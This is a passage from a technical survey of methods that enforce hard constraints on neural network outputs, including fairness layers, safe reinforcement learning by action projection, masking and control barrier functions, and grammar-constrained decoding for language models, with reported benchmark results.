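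This attack works only if the constraint matrix depends on the input. The rules of ordinary Sudoku never change, so Wong and colleagues used a variant in which the regions differ between puzzles. Engineers who enforce a fixed safety rule can check its matrix once, before the network is in use. They still have to trust the solver, and Wong and colleagues also found bugs that could make popular solvers return answers that violated the constraints.

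### Fairness layers

The rules so far mostly describe physical or engineering limits, but *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) uses the same kind of layer for a social rule. Its fairness layer takes a batch of predictions and finds the nearest batch in which two groups of people receive similar treatment. One version, demographic parity, requires the two groups' average predictions to differ by no more than a tolerance ε.

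How much this rule reduces accuracy depends on the recorded outcomes. Suppose two groups of equal size repay loans at rates of 60 and 50 per cent, and ε is 2 percentage points. Even a perfect predictor would have to close 8 points of the gap. Lowering every prediction for the first group by 0.04 and raising every prediction for the second by 0.04 does this with the least added error, increasing the mean squared error by 0.0016. The rule itself causes this increase, so a better layer could not remove it. The increase may not be a loss of capability, because if past discrimination caused part of the gap, a model that matches the records more closely isn't necessarily a better one.

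Other definitions of fairness don't have this drawback. Equalised residuals, for example, requires the model to overestimate or underestimate both groups by about the same amount on average. A perfect predictor makes no errors, so it already meets this requirement.

Enforcing the rule on each batch can also reduce the network's capability. If a batch contains one person from each group, demographic parity forces their predictions to be almost equal, whatever their circumstances. Larger batches allow more variation between individuals, but compliance in every batch doesn't guarantee compliance overall if the mix of groups varies between batches. Batches with high predictions might contain mostly one group, and batches with low predictions mostly the other. Troxell and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting overall gap. The bound is 0.26 if the groups are equal in size overall, their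 shares vary by up to 10 percentage points between batches, average predictions reach 0.6 and ε is 0.02.

For small batches, Troxell and colleagues replace the hard constraint with a penalty whose weight rises after a batch whose gap exceeds the tolerance and falls after one whose gap is within it. Individual batches can then violate the constraint, and the guarantee covers only the long-run average gap. They report better results than with penalties during training or projection added afterwards.

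The guarantee covers average scores, but equal averages can still lead to unequal decisions. Suppose three applicants from one group each score 0.6, and three from another score 0.9, 0.9 and 0. Both groups average 0.6, so the layer would leave the scores unchanged. A bank that approves everyone above 0.5 would accept all three applicants from the first group but only two from the second. Troxell and colleagues use averages because a constraint on the decisions themselves would be non-convex.

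## Constraints on actions in control and reinforcement learning

In most of the tests so far, the right answer obeyed the rule, so the rule itself did little to reduce performance. Control problems are often different, because the rule may forbid the most rewarding action. Suppose a robot has to reach a point 8 metres straight ahead, and a narrow flower bed crosses the route halfway along, extending 3 metres to each side. If the robot must not drive over the flowers, its shortest route is two straight lines of 5 metres each, which is 2 metres, or 25 per cent, longer than the direct route.

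### Policies, rewards and safe actions

Many controllers learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step, the network receives the state of the system, such as a car's position and speed, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The policy is the function from states to actions. Training changes the policy to increase the return, the sum of all future rewards (usually with later rewards counting for less).

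An action is safe only if the system can still satisfy the constraint at every later step. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second each second. When it is 10 metres from a wall, full braking is the only safe action, even though the car would not reach the wall for another second. The safe actions in a given state form the safe action set, which is the feasible set for the policy's output.

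To work out the set of safe actions, engineers need a model of the system that allows for the worst possible disturbances. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that a safety check may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. Rejecting safe actions can lower the return. A more precise check could recover that loss, so the loss comes from how the constraint is enforced.

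### Penalties, replacement, projection and masking

Suppose a policy can steer a car by up to 5 degrees either way, but at the current speed only angles between −1 and 1 degree are safe. If the policy's output is 3 degrees, engineers can deal with it in several ways:

- **Penalty:** The car steers by 3 degrees and the policy loses some reward. It may learn to avoid such actions, but only after trying them.
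- **Action replacement:** The software substitutes another safe action, either a random one or a fixed fallback such as 0 degrees.
- **Action projection:** The software substitutes the nearest safe action, which is 1 degree.
- **Action masking:** The software restricts the choice in advance. If the policy chooses from a list, the software blocks the unsafe actions, as in constrained decoding. For a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range to fit the safe one, so 3 degrees becomes 0.6. This also changes outputs that were already safe, such as 0.5 degrees, which becomes 0.1.

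### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns the requirement to stay in a safe region into a limit on each action. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the region and zero on its boundary. Each action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. This allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If h starts at h₀, then after time t it is at least h₀e^(−αt), which is always positive.

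For a robot moving straight towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. If the action is the robot's speed, h falls at that speed, so the rule limits the speed to αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot can move at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the wall, and up to 0.5 metres per second at 0.5 metres. A larger α allows a faster approach, so the choice of α affects how much the rule reduces performance.

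More generally, suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u when the action is u. The condition becomes

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

where ∇h(x) gives how fast h changes with each part of the state. In any given state, this is a linear inequality in u, like the factory's power limit, so the projection formula given earlier finds the nearest safe action.

A car's controls change its speed, which affects its distance from the wall only later. In such cases, engineers can use h₂ = dh/dt + κh as the barrier function, where κ is another positive constant. Keeping h₂ above zero ensures that dh/dt ≥ −κh, which is the original condition with κ in place of α. The car's speed toward the wall can then be at most κ times its distance from the wall.

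With κ = 1 per second, the barrier function limits a car 2 metres away to 2 metres per second, which is stricter than necessary because the brakes described above could stop it from about 4.5 metres per second. At 20 metres, the function allows 20 metres per second, which is too fast because the same car needs 40 metres to stop. Engineers have to check that the actions the condition requires are always available, and Krasowski and colleagues note that suitable functions are hard to find, especially when obstacles move.

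### A vehicle steering around obstacles

Min and Azizan used barrier functions to test HardNet-Aff on a simulated vehicle that had to approach a target without hitting two elliptical obstacles. The actions were the vehicle's forward and turning accelerations. The score, where lower was better, depended mainly on the squared distance from the target, summed over 50 time steps.

Each network learned a correction to an existing controller that did not account for the obstacles. The comparison also included a safety filter, which used no network. At every step, the filter took the existing controller's action and found the nearest one that satisfied the barrier conditions.

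| Method | Cost | Worst violation | Training time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 422 | 157.6 | 256 min | 0.23 ms |
| Penalised network | 480 | 6.9 | 255 min | 0.22 ms |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 | 638 min | 15.7 ms |
| HardNet-Aff | 519 | 0 | 370 min | 2.7 ms |
| Existing controller with filter | 948 | 0 | none | 579 ms |

HardNet-Aff's cost was 23 per cent higher than the unconstrained network's and 8 per cent higher than the penalised network's. To know exactly how much of the 23 per cent is unavoidable for a safe controller, we would need the cost of the best possible one, which Min and Azizan do not report. The penalised network's result gives a rough lower bound. A safe controller incurs no penalty, so the lowest possible sum of cost and penalty can't exceed the cost of the best safe controller. If the penalised network came close to minimising that sum, the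 best safe controller costs at least 480. It costs at most 519, because HardNet-Aff had that cost and violated no constraints.

If training brought the unconstrained and penalised networks close to their best possible results, the rule would account for at least 58 points of the 97-point increase in cost from 422 to 519, and enforcement for at most 39. The rule would therefore raise the lowest achievable cost by between 14 and 23 per cent, and HardNet-Aff would add at most 8 per cent to that.

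The rule in this test is also stricter than a ban on collisions. In the example routes that Min and Azizan plot, the penalised network appears to avoid both obstacles but still violates the barrier conditions. Part of the performance loss from enforcing the rule therefore comes from the safety margin in the barrier functions, and a smaller margin might reduce it.

The filter satisfied the same constraint as HardNet-Aff, but its cost was 83 per cent higher. It corrects one action at a time and can't plan a lower-cost route around the obstacles. The comparison probably overstates how much filtering raises the cost, because the networks were trained to reduce it and the existing controller was not. Applying the filter to the trained unconstrained network would have been a fairer test of adding safety after training.

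### OptLayer

In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained robot arms to reach a target without touching an obstacle. They first penalized collisions on a simulated two-joint arm, ending the attempt after any collision. With a penalty of 20 points, the arm never learned to avoid collisions, because it earned more reward by rushing to the target and sometimes hitting the obstacle. With a penalty of 1,000, it stayed near its starting position instead of reaching for the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 led to similar rewards, but the larger one halved the number of collisions.

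Pham and colleagues then tested their projection layer, OptLayer, on a simulated industrial arm with six joints, using 36 joint limits and 20 collision constraints. The collision constraints had the same form as a barrier condition, limiting how fast the arm could approach an obstacle based on the distance between them.

They compared training without the layer and three ways of training with it. The table shows how long each took to reach an average reward of 700.

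| Training | Attempts needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Layer, learning from the network's own actions | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Layer, learning from the corrected actions | not reached in 7,000 | – |
| Layer, learning from both | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

The arm never hit anything with the layer in place, while the network without it did not learn to avoid collisions reliably. Learning only from corrected actions failed, probably because they were too different from the actions the policy would have chosen. The version that learned fastest used both the corrected actions and the network's own actions, and reduced the reward for the network's own actions when they violated the constraints. The layer added 4 milliseconds to each 60-millisecond step, but training still took less time overall because it needed fewer attempts.

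The hard constraint did not visibly reduce performance here, partly because collisions were already heavily penalized without it. Each collision lost the arm 100 points and ended the attempt, so the arm could earn no more reward. The test doesn't show how much the constraint would have reduced performance if collisions had brought an advantage.

Pham and colleagues also tested the layer on a real robot arm. The policy trained without the layer reached a target behind a balloon but knocked the balloon over, while the policy trained with the layer went around it. They then trained the arm for six hours next to a cake, which it never touched.

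### Action aliasing

Projection can make a policy harder to train. In the steering example, outputs of 2, 3 and 5 degrees all become 1 degree, so they lead to the same next state and reward. If the best angle is 0, the reward doesn't reflect that 2 degrees was closer than 5. This is the action aliasing mentioned earlier in connection with gradient saturation.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies how the effects of projection depend on where engineers put it. The paper considers algorithms that train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the return. In one arrangement, the projection is part of the environment. If the policy outputs a steering angle of 3 degrees and the projection changes it to 1, the training algorithm treats that correction as part of how the car behaves. In the other arrangement, the projection is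 the policy's last layer, and training passes gradients through it.

The best achievable return is provably the same whether the projection is inside the policy or outside it. Projection leaves safe actions unchanged, so a policy with the projection outside can always output the action that a policy with the projection inside would take. The placement can therefore change only the resources needed to enforce the constraint.

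For some algorithms, even that doesn't change. A2C chooses actions partly at random and uses a critic that rates states, not actions. Markgraf and colleagues prove that every update to its weights is identical in both arrangements.

The placement of the projection matters for algorithms such as TD3, which train a deterministic policy using a critic that rates actions. If the projection is in the environment, a perfect critic gives every angle above 1 degree the same rating, so its slope there is zero. A real critic is approximate, and its errors can leave enough slope for the policy to keep learning. If the projection is inside the policy, its Jacobian completely removes that part of the gradient, regardless of the critic's accuracy.

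### Penalties for unsafe outputs

Engineers usually add a penalty to the projection, equal to a weight w times the squared distance between the policy's output and the nearest safe action. If the nearest safe action is 1 degree, an output of 3 degrees loses 4w points and an output of 5 degrees loses 16w, so the two outputs have different effects on training even though the projection maps both to the same action. If the projection is in the environment, engineers subtract the penalty from the reward.

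If the step that corrects unsafe outputs is part of the policy, developers can add a penalty for those outputs to the policy's training loss. This pushes unsafe outputs only to the edge of the safe set, where the penalty becomes zero. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a penalty critic, a network that estimates total future penalties. Training with this critic can move the policy's outputs further inside the safe set if that will prevent later corrections.

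These options were tested on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, getting a robot to a goal with an obstacle in the way, and controlling a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives average returns with TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For the versions with penalties, it gives the best result from four values of w.

| Task | In environment | In environment, with penalty | In policy | In policy, with added loss | In policy, with penalty critic |
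|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a penalty, putting the projection inside the policy gave much worse results on three of the four tasks, and some training runs failed to converge. With a penalty, this approach roughly matched or beat the environment version on every task. The penalty critic did best where safety and performance mostly agreed, and the added loss did best in navigation, where the best safe action is usually on the edge of the safe set.

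Choosing the best of four weights favours the versions with penalties, and results varied widely between runs. Training with the projection inside the policy took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long because it required differentiating through a solver. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster layers such as Πnet to shorten the training time.

Penalties can also make a policy too cautious. On the pendulum, the largest penalty in the environment version eliminated corrections, but the return fell from −11.5 to −45.5. In the building task, a penalty weight of 1 reduced the average number of corrections from 17 to zero and the return from −16.1 to −23.1. Since the projection already guaranteed safety, these losses came from the penalty rather than the rule.

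The choice of learning algorithm sometimes mattered more than the placement or the penalty. In navigation, A2C without a penalty achieved a return of −19.5, better than any version of TD3. Adding the largest penalty to A2C's reward lowered the return to −56.1 and increased the average number of corrections from 57 to 100.

### A benchmark of provably safe methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared three safeguards (projection, replacement and masking) on two balancing tasks, a pendulum and a drone, with random disturbances. They used the same set of safe states for every method, and trained with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. The networks without a safeguard still broke the safety rule after their performance levelled off. None of the safeguarded networks broke it, even during training.

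On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and needed far fewer corrections than projection. This is probably because projection chooses an action on the edge of the safe set, which often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step. A random safe action is usually further from the edge.

Masking worked well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the drone. The version tested could represent the safe actions only as a box centred on the middle of the full range, so it could exclude many safe actions. Its lower reward may come from this restriction rather than from masking itself.

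Subtracting a fixed penalty for each correction improved both replacement and projection. Both then earned more reward than the average network without a safeguard, so the safety rule did not measurably reduce performance. This is plausible for a balancing task, because states near the balance point are both the safest and the most rewarding. In the vehicle test, obstacles blocked the best route, so safety and performance conflicted.

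## How constrained decoding changes a language model's output

Constrained decoding applies action masking to text. It can change which answer a language model gives, even when the model's most probable answer already fits the format.

### The masking algorithm

A language model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, about 128,000 for Llama 3. The software normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probability the model gives it, although greedy decoding always picks the most likely one. The probability of a complete output is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

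Masking uses a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output, and a parser, which tracks the text's position in that grammar. At each step, the parser finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid output, and the software blocks all others before choosing the next token. The parser then updates its position.

Suppose the format requires a number after `{"age": ` and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark, 0.3 to "4" and 0.1 to "5". The quotation mark would start a piece of text, so the software blocks it and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4. The probabilities of "4" and "5" become 0.75 and 0.25.

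*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that masking works with any model that generates text one token at a time, but only if the software has access to the next-token probabilities. Companies that offer models over the internet often keep these probabilities private, so users depend on whatever masking the company provides. For the Anthropic and xAI models that Lee and colleagues tested, masking was available only for JSON.

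The guarantee also covers only finished outputs. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) used masking to enforce JSON format in answers to school maths problems, but 12 per cent of the answers from one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, weren't valid JSON. The researchers limited reasoning to 600 tokens, so these answers probably ran out of tokens before the closing brace.

### How masking distorts the choice

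Suppose a form asks for the capital of France and accepts only "Paris" or "The Hague". The model starts with "The" with probability 0.9, because it would usually write "The capital of France is Paris", and with "Paris" with probability 0.1. After "The", it would write "Hague" and stop with probability 0.01. After "Paris", it would stop with probability 0.9.

The mask allows "The" because "The Hague" is a valid answer. With masking, the model therefore picks "The" 90 per cent of the time. The mask then allows only "Hague", so the form ends up with the wrong answer 90 per cent of the time.

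Without a mask, the model would write exactly "The Hague" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and exactly "Paris" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. "The Hague" therefore accounts for 0.009/0.099, or about 9 per cent, of the total probability of valid outputs. *AdapTrack* (2025) proposes that a constraint should leave the ratio between any two valid outputs' probabilities unchanged. In this example, masking changes the ratio of "Paris" to "The Hague" from 10:1 to 1:9.

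The format allows the right answer, so this error comes entirely from how the format is enforced. Like the safety filter in the vehicle test, the mask works one step at a time, without accounting for how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the effect on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. When asked for a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1, the model succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. They then used masking to impose a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings that start with 1, and the success rate fell to 30 per cent. The model chose 0 as the first digit about half the time, and the mask then forced it to write 00000.

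*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens and a larger one check them.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues use the term grammar-aligned decoding for sampling valid outputs in the model's own proportions. To do this exactly, the software would choose each token with a probability proportional to

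p × c

where p is the model's probability for the token, and c is the chance that the output would turn out valid if the model continued freely from there. In the example, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 for "The" and 0.1 × 0.9 for "Paris", which are the right proportions. Masking treats c as 1 for every token that could lead to a valid output, however unlikely that is.

Calculating c means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵¹ continuations of ten tokens. There is no general shortcut, because each token's probability depends on all the text before it.

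Rejection sampling avoids the calculation by letting the model generate text without constraints and discarding invalid outputs. The valid outputs that remain occur in exactly the right proportions. In the example, 9.9 per cent of outputs are valid, so each valid output takes about ten attempts. A long output in a strict format could take millions.

Park and colleagues' own method, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and updates its estimates of c after each output. If the first output is "The Hague", ASAp records that the mask blocked 99 per cent of the probability after "The" and lowers its estimate of c for "The" from 1 to 0.01. The chance that the next output starts with "The" then falls from 90 to about 8 per cent. Once "Paris" has also come up, the estimate for "Paris" becomes 0.9 and the proportions are exact. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates always converge on the true values,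 but the first output is as distorted as under ordinary masking, and real grammars have far more branches to explore than this example.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) treats masking and ASAp as one algorithm that goes back a different distance when a token is blocked. Masking goes back one token, while ASAp goes back to the beginning. The paper's compromise, AprAD, goes back a random distance, most often to a recent point where the model had several likely next tokens. Going back further keeps the relative probabilities of allowed outputs closer to the model's own but takes longer.

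Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, estimate c in advance. Their method, SHIM, generates 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar and records which are valid. It then trains a small model to predict validity from the parser's position and the next token. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction. Blocked tokens remain blocked, so the format guarantee still holds.

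They compared the methods on 14 grammars for short logical formulas, using a model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average distance from the correct proportions, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Method | Average distance | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | 3.40 |
| Masking | 0.16 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.35 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.04 | 2.52 |
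| SHIM, small neural network | 0.03 | 3.64 |

ASAp was further from the target than plain masking on 11 of the 14 grammars. Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 outputs per grammar, so this result doesn't contradict the proof of convergence, but it shows how slow convergence can be. On a full grammar for SQL, a language for querying databases, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output. SHIM took 3 to 4 seconds, though its logistic-regression version was closer to the target than masking on only three of four SQL queries.

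Other corrections were also slower than SHIM. The method in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid output.

*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself with the mask in place and rewards it for good complete outputs. This resembles training a network with its projection layer, which usually worked much better than adding the layer after training.

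All the sampling methods are designed to reproduce the model's own probabilities, so they can't help when the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, or when asking for a format itself lowers accuracy.

### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower expected accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt, the reasoning before the answer and the required format must be the same with and without the mask, and the grammar must allow the right answer. The proof is short:

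1. Let Z₁ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at the first step of the answer, Z₂ at the second, and so on. Masking divides each allowed token's probability by the Z for that step.
2. The masked probability of a complete valid answer is therefore its original probability divided by Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T, where T is the number of steps.
3. No Z is greater than 1, so neither is their product. Dividing by it can't make the probability smaller.
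4. Expected accuracy is the probability of the right answer, so it can't fall. It rises if the mask blocks any token with a nonzero probability on the way to the right answer.

In the example, the unmasked model writes exactly "Paris" with probability 0.09. The mask blocks nothing at the first step, so Z₁ = 1. At the second step, it blocks everything except stopping, so Z₂ = 0.9. The masked probability is therefore 0.09/0.9 = 0.1. Masking raises accuracy from 9 to 10 per cent, while grammar-aligned decoding would raise it to 91 per cent. The proof is compatible with the distortion because masking is no worse than using the unmasked model, but it can be far worse than the best method that obeys the format.

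Under greedy decoding, masking doesn't change an output that is already correct and valid, because the mask never blocks any of its tokens.

#### A lenient grader

The 9 per cent figure counts "The capital of France is Paris" as wrong because the form doesn't accept it, though a human reader would. If every output except "The Hague" contains the right answer, a lenient grader would give the unmasked model 99 per cent and the masked model still only 10 per cent. The proof no longer applies, because the grammar now blocks answers that the grader accepts.

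Nguyen and colleagues found a common case of this. Models often wrap JSON in a code fence, a pair of markers that make a web page display text as code. Many programs remove the fence, but the mask in these tests blocked it, so the study counted fenced answers as failures. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the grammar should allow every format the grader accepts.

A strict grader can make a model look much less capable than it is without masking. When Gemma2-9B answered the maths problems in JSON, only 0.2 per cent of its answers were valid without masking, compared with all of them with masking. A fair grader would accept any answer that the program receiving it can read.

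#### An answer before the reasoning

Some schemas put the answer field before the reasoning field, which forces the model to answer before it reasons. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time after reasoning and 40 per cent of the time without it. Under such a schema, the proof guarantees only that masking won't reduce accuracy below 40 per cent.

A grammar can also interfere with reasoning written before the answer. The proof still holds for the reasoning and answer together if the grammar allows every text that leads to the right answer. JSON doesn't allow every such text, because a JSON string can't contain a literal line break. A model that normally sets out its working on separate lines has to write it differently, which could help or hurt accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effect on accuracy is generally unpredictable once the constraint covers the reasoning.

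#### A grammar without the right answer

If a field accepts only whole numbers and the right answer is 2.5, masking guarantees a wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested a milder case by having models classify film reviews. The prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Good" or "Bad". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, so the models usually found an allowed word with the right meaning. Masking is therefore useful for avoiding particular words, but it is a weak way to stop a model from expressing an idea.

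A grammar can also improve the output by supplying true information about the answer, as conservation laws do in climate models. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. It correctly listed o, y, a and a in its reasoning, but then answered "oya". When the mask required exactly four letters, it answered "oyaa".

### Grammars that leave no room for reasoning

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) proves that a very restrictive grammar can limit which problems a language model can solve. A model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Earlier work showed that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a circuit of fixed depth can do the same calculation. Such a circuit can get wider as the input grows, but it can't perform more steps in sequence. The problems that these circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.

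If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model produces one token and can solve only problems in TC⁰. Determining whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets is believed to be outside this class. If so, no model with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly under this grammar for networks of every size. The same limit applies whenever the grammar allows only a fixed, finite set of answers.

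Reasoning tokens remove this limit because the model can read what it has already written. For example, it can list the points reachable after one street, then after two. Banerjee and colleagues show that, for any computation, some fixed-depth model can carry it out by writing one token per step. If the grammar allows reasoning before the final answer, the model regains this ability and its answer still fits the format.

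The loss comes from the missing reasoning, not from blocking tokens. An unmasked model that answers "yes" or "no" immediately has the same limit, so the result is consistent with the no-harm proof. The result also concerns inputs of unlimited size, so a particular model might still handle every network its users need. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a similar limit applies to grammars with infinitely many valid outputs, which include most JSON schemas.

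### Alternating free and constrained text

CRANE, the method that Banerjee and colleagues propose, applies the grammar only to marked parts of the output. The prompt asks the model to put mathematical expressions between double angle brackets, as in "She has n apples and eats two, which leaves <<n - 2>>". The model writes freely until it produces the opening brackets. The software then masks tokens that would violate the grammar until the closing brackets appear. After that the model can write freely again, and the process can repeat several times in one answer.

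CRANE does not force the model to write the opening brackets, so its guarantee of valid output is weaker than that of ordinary masking. In tests of nine models on maths problems, 88 to 100 per cent of CRANE's expressions were valid.

In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) criticize CRANE for also constraining expressions in the middle of the reasoning. Their alternative, In-Writing, lets the model generate freely until it produces a trigger token, then constrains the output to the required format until that format is complete. An opening brace can serve as the trigger, but one may appear in the reasoning and cut it short. Using only the end-of-text token as the trigger almost eliminates this problem, because the model produces it when it has finished.

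### How much masking slows generation

The simplest parser would check every token in the vocabulary at every step, or about 151,000 tokens for Alibaba's Qwen models and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3. The delay from these checks matters most for small models, which take little time to produce each token.

Current software does much of this work in advance. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) group all possible parser positions by the tokens they allow, so the software then only needs to look up the current group. This produced masks up to 700 times as fast as earlier methods did for programming languages, and up to 30 times as fast for JSON. Overall generation was almost as fast as without a grammar.

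Preparing complex grammars can be slow. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports that earlier software took tens of minutes to prepare common grammars, and that its own software is about 18 times as fast. Preparation is worthwhile when many requests use the same grammar. It is harder for AI agents because their formats can change during a task. *XGrammar-2* (2026) is designed for this case.

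In the data-extraction test described earlier, masking added about 9 per cent to the median response time. It can save time overall if it shortens outputs. In Özgü and colleagues' SQL tests, masked outputs took 3.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.2 seconds for unconstrained ones.

Letting a model reason freely can add much more computation than applying the mask. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced an average of 27 tokens when the grammar applied from the start and 159 with CRANE. Almost all the extra tokens were reasoning, since the same model produced 155 when it reasoned without a grammar. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, In-Writing also added fewer than 15 tokens to free reasoning, while a second model call to convert the free answer into the required format nearly doubled the number of tokens.

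## What constrained decoding costs in accuracy

The proof that masking does no harm assumes that the prompt, the reasoning and the accepted answers stay the same. In most experiments at least one of them changes along with the mask, so published results range from large losses to large gains.

### An early finding and a rebuttal

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five language models on classification and reasoning tasks. The reasoning tasks were solving school maths problems, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects as people swapped them. The team compared free answers with formatted answers produced in three ways: asking for the format in the prompt, switching on the "JSON mode" that model providers offer, and letting the model answer freely, then converting the answer in a second step.

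On the reasoning tasks, accuracy usually fell as the format became stricter. JSON mode did worst in most cases, while converting a free-form answer to the required format afterward barely reduced accuracy. On the classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free-form answers, probably because it narrowed the choice of answers.

Some of the largest losses occurred without any mask. These are the percentages of maths problems solved when only the prompt asked for a format:

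| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON with named fields requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

About 60 per cent of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to these problems had syntax errors, which could explain most of its 63-point fall. GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost no such errors, so its loss must have another cause. On the last-letter task in JSON mode, all its responses put the answer before the reasoning. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs* traces double-digit losses in Google's Gemini to the same problem. Gemini wrote the answer first even though the schema listed the reasoning field first.

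In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the results on behalf of .txt, which develops the masking software Outlines. One objection was that the prompts for free-form and formatted answers differed. In one JSON-mode test of Llama 3 8B, the prompt told the model to use a tool but didn't mention JSON or name the fields.

Kurt also objected to using a second language model to extract the final answers, because the extraction method strongly affects the score. On the same set of recorded free-form answers to the last-letter task, a strict text search for the requested wording gave an accuracy of 35 per cent, the language model gave 57 per cent, and a more flexible text search gave 61 per cent.

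Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B. Masking raised accuracy from 77 to 78 per cent on the maths problems, from 73 to 77 per cent on the last-letter questions and from 41 to 44 per cent on the swapped-object questions. These gains are small, since 4 points on the 150 last-letter questions is six answers. Both last-letter runs asked for JSON, so comparing them measures the effect of the mask but not the effect of asking for JSON. The mask also required exactly four capital letters, which gave the model some information about the right answer.

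Nguyen and colleagues later found more faults in the original prompts, some of which told models to pick one of four options and then listed seven. Tam and colleagues had also tested a stricter masking service on GPT-4o-mini, with results closer to Kurt's. Accuracy was 2.9 points lower than with free answers on the maths problems, 1.1 points lower on the swapped-object problems, and 3.0 points higher on the last-letter problems. All three differences are smaller than the typical variation between prompts.

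### Separating the request from the mask

Lee and colleagues designed *The Format Tax* to measure the two effects separately. They gave ten models 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles, and asked for the answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Every format had a place for reasoning before the answer. The grader accepted correct answers even if the format was wrong.

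Each prompt was run with and without a mask. In the six open-weight models, a prompt with the grammar and worked examples lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 1.6 points. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the prompt alone.

The next table shows averages over the three tasks, all available formats and several prompt versions. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the last column covers only JSON.

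| Model | Accuracy of free answers | Change with request | Change with request and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
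| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

The last three models, available only through their developers' services, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether this comes from training on structured output, other training or the models' size. Most of the gains for GPT-5.4-nano and Grok were on the logic puzzles, where the template seems to have led the models to work through the clues more reliably. Models therefore don't always do best when they answer freely.

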